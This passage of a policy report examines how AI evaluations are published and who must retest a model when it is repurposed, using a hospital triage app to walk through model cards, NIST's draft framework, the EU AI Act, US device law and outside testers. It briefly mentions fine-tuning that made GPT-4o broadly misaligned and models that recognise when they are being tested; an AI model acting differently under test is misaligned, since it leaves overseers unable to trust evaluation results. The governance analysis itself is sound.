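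The third proposal is to publish the method and keep the items private. The evaluator explains how it collected and checked the items, how many there are of each kind and how it scores the answers, and adds a few examples written for publication. ISED recommends this for dangerous subjects. For ordinary benchmarks, it suggests releasing part of the set and holding back the rest, so that comparing a model's scores on the two parts can reveal contamination. Holding back only a few items won't be enough, because developers can imitate the published ones. How much to withhold is still under debate.

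For most purposes, publishing the method is the best of the three options. Readers can then judge whether the test fits a new use, and other teams can build their own versions with fresh items, which is more convincing than rerunning the old ones. Readers still can't check that the private items match their description, so an independent person should inspect a random sample and publish a short statement of the findings. This requires no government programme or new hardware.

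Saban and ISED make incompatible recommendations about publishing attacks. Saban says that researchers should release the full text of their attacks or the model that writes them, because their results are otherwise impossible to reproduce. ISED would keep anything that could help an attacker out of public reports. Their disagreement depends on how often criminals reuse published attacks, but neither offers evidence of this. A reasonable compromise is to give the text to the affected companies and a trusted institute immediately, and to publish it when the attack no longer works on any model still in use. That may take a long time, because people can keep running an open model for years after its maker has replaced it.

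The hospital's choice is easier because its messages come from patients, so it couldn't publish them even if contamination weren't a concern. It can publish its one-page protocol, the number of messages about each type of complaint and ten invented examples. If its interpreter finds that the app mistakes "my heart is heavy" for sadness, the hospital can publish that too, since attackers gain nothing from it and another hospital's patients might use the same phrase.

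## Who must test again when a model is repurposed

The hospital's protocol covers one version of its app, built on one version of somebody else's model. If the maker later replaces that model, or a children's clinic asks to use the app, somebody has to test again. It isn't obvious who, because the people who can fix a fault are often not the ones who would notice it.

### From the maker to the patient

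*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the organisations involved into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who build a model into a product) and deployers (who use the product). The hospital is a fine-tuner, an integrator and a deployer. If it shares the app with the children's clinic, the clinic is only a deployer.

| Party | What it knows | What it can test | What it can change |
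|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Training data, unpublished test results, faults in earlier versions | The general model, with and without its safeguards | The weights, the safeguards and how long a version stays on sale |
| Hospital, as developer | Its instructions, guidelines and fine-tuning messages | The complete app on stored messages | Everything except the original model |
| Clinic, as deployer | Its own patients, and what happened to them afterwards | The finished app with its own cases | Who uses the app, and whether a nurse checks the replies |
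| Patient | The symptoms, and whether the advice turned out wrong | Very little | What to type, and whether to phone instead |

A patient may be the first to learn that the advice was bad, but probably won't know whose model produced it. The maker could retrain the model, but won't hear about the patient unless the clinic tells the hospital and the hospital tells the maker. The chain would be longer if the hospital had started from a medical version that a university had fine-tuned from an open model. The hospital would then be relying on two sets of tests, neither run on the weights it uses.

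### Model cards for models that other people modify

The handover is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The maker often has no contract with the people who do this and no way to find them, so the model card may be all they get from the maker.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 75.2% had specific information about safety, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

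The 75.2% is probably too generous. The team searched the cards for words related to each risk, and its list for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentions "coding capabilities" would count as mentioning weapons. This may be why weapons ranked second among the topics, with 256 models.

The complaints about the content of model cards are more convincing than the counts. Many cards include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe what was tested or when the safeguards failed. Cards also rarely list the other models used in developing this one. If the model was trained on another model's answers, it may also have picked up that model's refusal patterns, and a downstream developer can't tell.

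Chae and colleagues propose a safety card whose findings all apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update the card or replace it with new evaluations, and should at least spot-check the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. Paramkusham's three financial versions of Gemma-2 differed greatly in how often they refused harmful requests, which supports testing each version again.

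But that result counts against another part of the proposal, the template's principle of "provenance over benchmarks", which makes numerical safety results optional and gives priority to a model's origins. Paramkusham's three versions had identical origins, and only a test could distinguish them. The checklist for medical content is also too crude for the hospital. It has a box for models that refer users to medical professionals, and an app that tells a man having a heart attack to see a doctor this week could qualify for it.

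The release-only rule works well for labels, but it shouldn't stop the hospital from using older findings to decide what to test first. A fault found in the parent model is a good first thing to check for in models derived from it.

Use policies don't solve the problem either. Of the 500 models, 61.4% have permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights and leave little legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, mostly combine Apache 2.0 with a usage policy that their model cards don't mention. American courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that users didn't have to click. Chae and colleagues suggest a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached. This would make a ban on medical use easier to enforce, but they concede that makers of open models usually can't monitor what people do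 with them. A hospital would mainly learn from such a ban that nobody has tested the model for the hospital's purposes.

### Fitting the tests to the application

A hospital that has to test for itself needs to decide what to test. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for this, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives rather than from a list of tests that every system must pass. It then puts together an assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

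There are four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names. The hospital might go through them like this:

| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that its main worry is an emergency that the app grades too low, and name the person who will act on the results |
| Define and construct | Choose a replay of old emergencies, a red-team campaign and a trial with volunteers, and define a missed emergency |
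| Apply and measure | Run all three on the same frozen version and record the app's searches as well as its replies |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Ask why volunteers ignored advice that nurses had graded as correct, and whether the evidence is good enough for release |

The last stage matters because different tests will often give conflicting results, as they did in NIST's own ARIA pilot. Marks, a risk consultant, reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods and warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. He would ask four questions about any vendor's test report: what the testers were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what the testers left out. A buyer can ask all four without knowing machine learning.

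The framework's flexibility, which Marks regards as a strength, helps organisations that want an accurate result, but it also lets those that want a good score pick easy events. Nothing in a voluntary method prevents this. The framework also does not specify which party in the chain should run the assessment. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does assign responsibility, and it treats a change to a model differently from a change of purpose.

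The Act requires makers of "general-purpose" models, roughly what this report calls foundation models, to give companies that build on them information to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the intended tasks and use policies, the technical specifications, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. The list doesn't include test results or known failures, which the hospital needs most. Makers of open-source models are exempt from this duty if they meet certain conditions, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is that powerful if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

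Someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a model's maker only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, they have to document only what they changed. The hospital is nowhere near this limit. A common estimate for the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens (word pieces) processed

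If the model has 100 billion weights and the hospital trains it three times over on 5,000 messages of 200 tokens each, the training takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly two million times what the hospital used.

The rule spares small developers a lot of paperwork, as intended. It would be useless for deciding whether a model needs testing again, because Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with just 6,000 examples. The Commission's guidelines on this point aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

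A change of purpose has much greater consequences. Annex III of the Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. An app that decides whether a patient should call an ambulance could well be one. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who makes a general system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, the party legally responsible for it. The hospital would probably be the provider anyway, because it developed the app under its own name. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that operators must anticipate such changes, because a new use alone can move a system into a stricter category.

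According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, draft guidelines treat a whole system as high-risk if one of its modules has a high-risk use. The triage app would therefore still be high-risk if it were split into modules or included an appointment calendar.

The EU amended Article 25 in July 2026, and the new text is much more useful to downstream developers. When somebody else turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That sentence would be easy to add, and the provider would lose very little business if most of its customers have low-risk uses.

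Under a second route in the same article, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The maker of a model with millions of downloads probably couldn't sign an agreement with every hospital. But the duty gives a hospital that pays for its model a good basis for negotiation, and the EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms.

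Most of this isn't in force yet. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explain.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for makers that don't comply |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
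| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The hospital's app could fall under either of the last two rows. A medical product that needs an outside assessment under existing law is also high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A hospital that launches before December 2027 can ask for the list of failure modes, but the AI Act probably won't yet oblige the maker to provide it.

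The Act doesn't clearly require the children's clinic to test the app again. The clause on changed purposes covers only systems that weren't high-risk before, and the app already is. Another clause covers substantial modifications to high-risk systems, but a clinic that starts using an adults' app for children hasn't modified anything. The clinic would be ignoring the instructions for use, which the Act separately forbids deployers to do, but it is debatable whether it would also become the provider, with a provider's duty to test.

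### Intended use in American device law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the evidence its medical device rules require has long depended on a product's intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a device if its seller intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from labels, advertising and the seller's other statements. A model that falls outside the device rules as a general chatbot can therefore become subject to them once a company offers it for assessing chest pain.

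Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device with the same intended use. FDA regulations require a new submission after a major change in intended use, or after any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Evidence that an app works for adults wouldn't automatically support selling it for children, even if the code hadn't changed.

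In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, if the clinicians can review the reasons for the advice themselves. An app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. An exemption for licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice might cover a hospital's in-house app, but that is arguable. It wouldn't cover an app the hospital sells to others.

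Since 2022, the law has also let a company agree with the FDA in advance on future changes and the tests each change must pass. The company can then make those changes without a new submission. This works well when a hospital refreshes its fine-tuning every autumn, but much less well when it replaces the underlying model, because the hospital can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet.

### State laws and the White House accord

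The newer American measures focus on the largest developers and the gravest risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues note that only a few closed models are known or expected to exceed 10²⁶ operations, so the law does not cover most open-weight models.

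The law requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An app that missed one heart attack a week, in different towns, would never reach that threshold, because each would be a separate incident.

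New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has stricter checks. From 2028, frontier developers above the same revenue threshold must pay for independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The hospital could learn from these audits whether the maker does what it promised, but not whether the model recognises a heart attack.

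The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. All six are large suppliers of models or chips. The accord does not require downstream developers to test new uses, and the three state laws are also written for companies far larger than most downstream developers. The remaining safeguards in the United States are the device rules, ordinary liability and the hospital's own caution.

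### Outside testers

An outside tester could in principle check the maker's claims once for everyone who builds on the model. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with such testers. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the testers' independence, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will produce meaningful oversight. Independence depends largely on who pays the tester, who chooses the questions and who can stop publication. If the tester needs the maker's consent to publish, the hospital may never see the results.

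The questions a tester can answer depend on how much access they have. Through the public interface, they can find failures but can't tell whether the model itself or a filter prevented other failures. To find out, they need a version without safeguards. Checking whether test questions were in the training data requires searching that data, and checking whether the model recognises tests requires reading its hidden reasoning. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, argues that credible audits require deep and secure access to non-public information. It also points out that signatories of the EU's code of practice already have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

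Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that leading companies have now promised access to their operations, and that the remaining problem is to make the results useful. This is right, because full access doesn't help if the test method can't separate safe models from unsafe ones. The hospital would learn more from a modest test through the public interface, using a method that has found planted faults before. Access widens the choice of tests, but someone still has to choose well and publish enough for others to judge the choice.

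Many useful testers have no agreement with the model's maker. They may be academics, journalists or nurses curious about a reply. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies and describes the risks these testers face. They need an account, which the company can restrict, and many companies block requests that would reveal a safety problem. A nurse who repeatedly asks a chatbot for dangerous medical advice to test whether it complies looks much like a user who wants the advice.

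The usual proposal is a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules, such as reporting what they find and leaving other people's data alone. Companies worry that abusers would claim to be researchers. Requiring prompt reports makes that excuse harder to use, since an abuser has little reason to describe the abuse to the company.

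A promise of protection is of little use if nobody receives the report. Suppose the hospital finds that the model interprets "my heart is heavy" as sadness. A good report would include everything needed to repeat the failure and show whether it also occurs in the general model, without the hospital's instructions and fine-tuning. If it does, other hospitals probably have the same problem and should be told; otherwise, the hospital should fix it itself. Software companies have handled security bugs in roughly this way for decades. A language model is harder to repair, because no single line of code is at fault and a fix for one phrase may not work for others.

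### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) offers the best evidence so far on what happens after evaluators report their findings. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations of leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and could be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

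For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or access restriction, that the company explicitly connected to the finding. The study also found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in policy to some degree, with binding action in only one case.

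Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems counted as getting no response, either quietly or in the next model without crediting anyone. But when a fix isn't announced, a downstream developer such as a hospital that has read about the fault can't tell whether the current version still has it, so it has to run the test again. The findings also concern the severe hazards in companies' safety frameworks, which get the most attention, so reports of ordinary medical errors might get even fewer responses.

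The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Requiring a response is the least demanding of these, and it would help the hospital a good deal. If makers had to answer each serious finding publicly within a fixed time, even just to say "we disagree", downstream developers would know whether the maker accepted the finding.

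### The maker or the deployer

The first argument for making the maker responsible for testing is that it avoids duplicate work. If 1,000 hospitals build on one model and each spends 200 hours looking for the same fault, they use 200,000 hours on work the maker could have done once. The maker also has information that others can't get, such as the training data and the faults of earlier versions, and it is the only party that can change the original weights. A small clinic may have nobody who knows how to run a test, so if the law leaves testing to the clinic, the model may not be tested at all.

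However, the maker doesn't know what the product is, because it has never seen the hospital's guidelines, its patients or the four buttons on the screen. If the maker were liable for every use, it would have a strong reason to forbid the risky ones in its terms and then not check whether users comply. The exception in Article 25 already makes this attractive.

The argument for making the deployer test again is that it knows how the model will be used. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people with a chatbot did no better at judging urgency than people without one, and no test of the model alone could have revealed that. The deployer also decides whether to release the product, sees the results and can withdraw it the same day. EU and American law both tend to support this view for medical uses, since they place the main duties on whoever gives the system its medical purpose.

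The weakness of this position is that it can make deployers responsible for faults they had no way to find. If the maker changes a filter without telling a hospital that uses the model, the hospital won't know that its test evidence is out of date.

It makes most sense for whoever puts a model to a new use to run the final test of the complete product, and for the maker to be held responsible for gaps in knowledge that only it can fill. The maker should announce every change to the model, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. If it knowingly sells to hospitals, a clause in its terms shouldn't release it from these duties. The argument for giving the maker more responsibility is much stronger where downstream users can't test effectively. For example, hospitals can't sensibly check whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, and they shouldn't each have to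 try.

### The hospital after a model update

Suppose in March the maker announces a better model and says it will withdraw the version named in the hospital's protocol in 90 days. The hospital's fine-tuning applies only to the old weights, so the hospital has to redo it. Under the release-only rule, all the hospital's safety findings lapse.

The hospital should first ask the maker what changed, which failures it knows of and whether the safeguards are the same. It then fine-tunes the new model, freezes the app and runs both versions on the same 600 messages. If the developers have studied the old 300 emergencies while improving the app, they should use new ones for the decision.

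Suppose the old version missed one of 300 emergencies and the new one misses three. That difference could easily be chance, so the hospital can't say that the new version is worse. But the release rule concerns whether the app is good enough. With three misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.6%, above the promised 2%, so the new version fails even if its model scores higher on every medical exam.

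The hospital can try again, perhaps with a follow-up question about other symptoms, and test the result on emergencies it hasn't used yet. If it runs out of time, it should go back to having nurses answer the phone. The 90 days' notice belongs in the contract because without it, the hospital might not have had even that choice.

Some changes come without an announcement. To catch them, the hospital could send the same 50 messages through the app every night, with the randomness turned off where the maker allows it. If an update alters the urgency level on 5% of such messages, the chance that at least one of the 50 changes is:

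1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Some replies may vary even without an update, so the hospital first needs a few weeks of normal results for comparison. A change from those results is a good reason to run the full test, though it doesn't prove that the app has become dangerous.

The clinic needs to help test the app for children, because the hospital's protocol excluded them from the start. It can supply children's messages and a paediatric nurse to grade them, while the hospital's developers run the test and make any repairs. The clinic shouldn't switch the app on until they have finished, however well the update went for adults.
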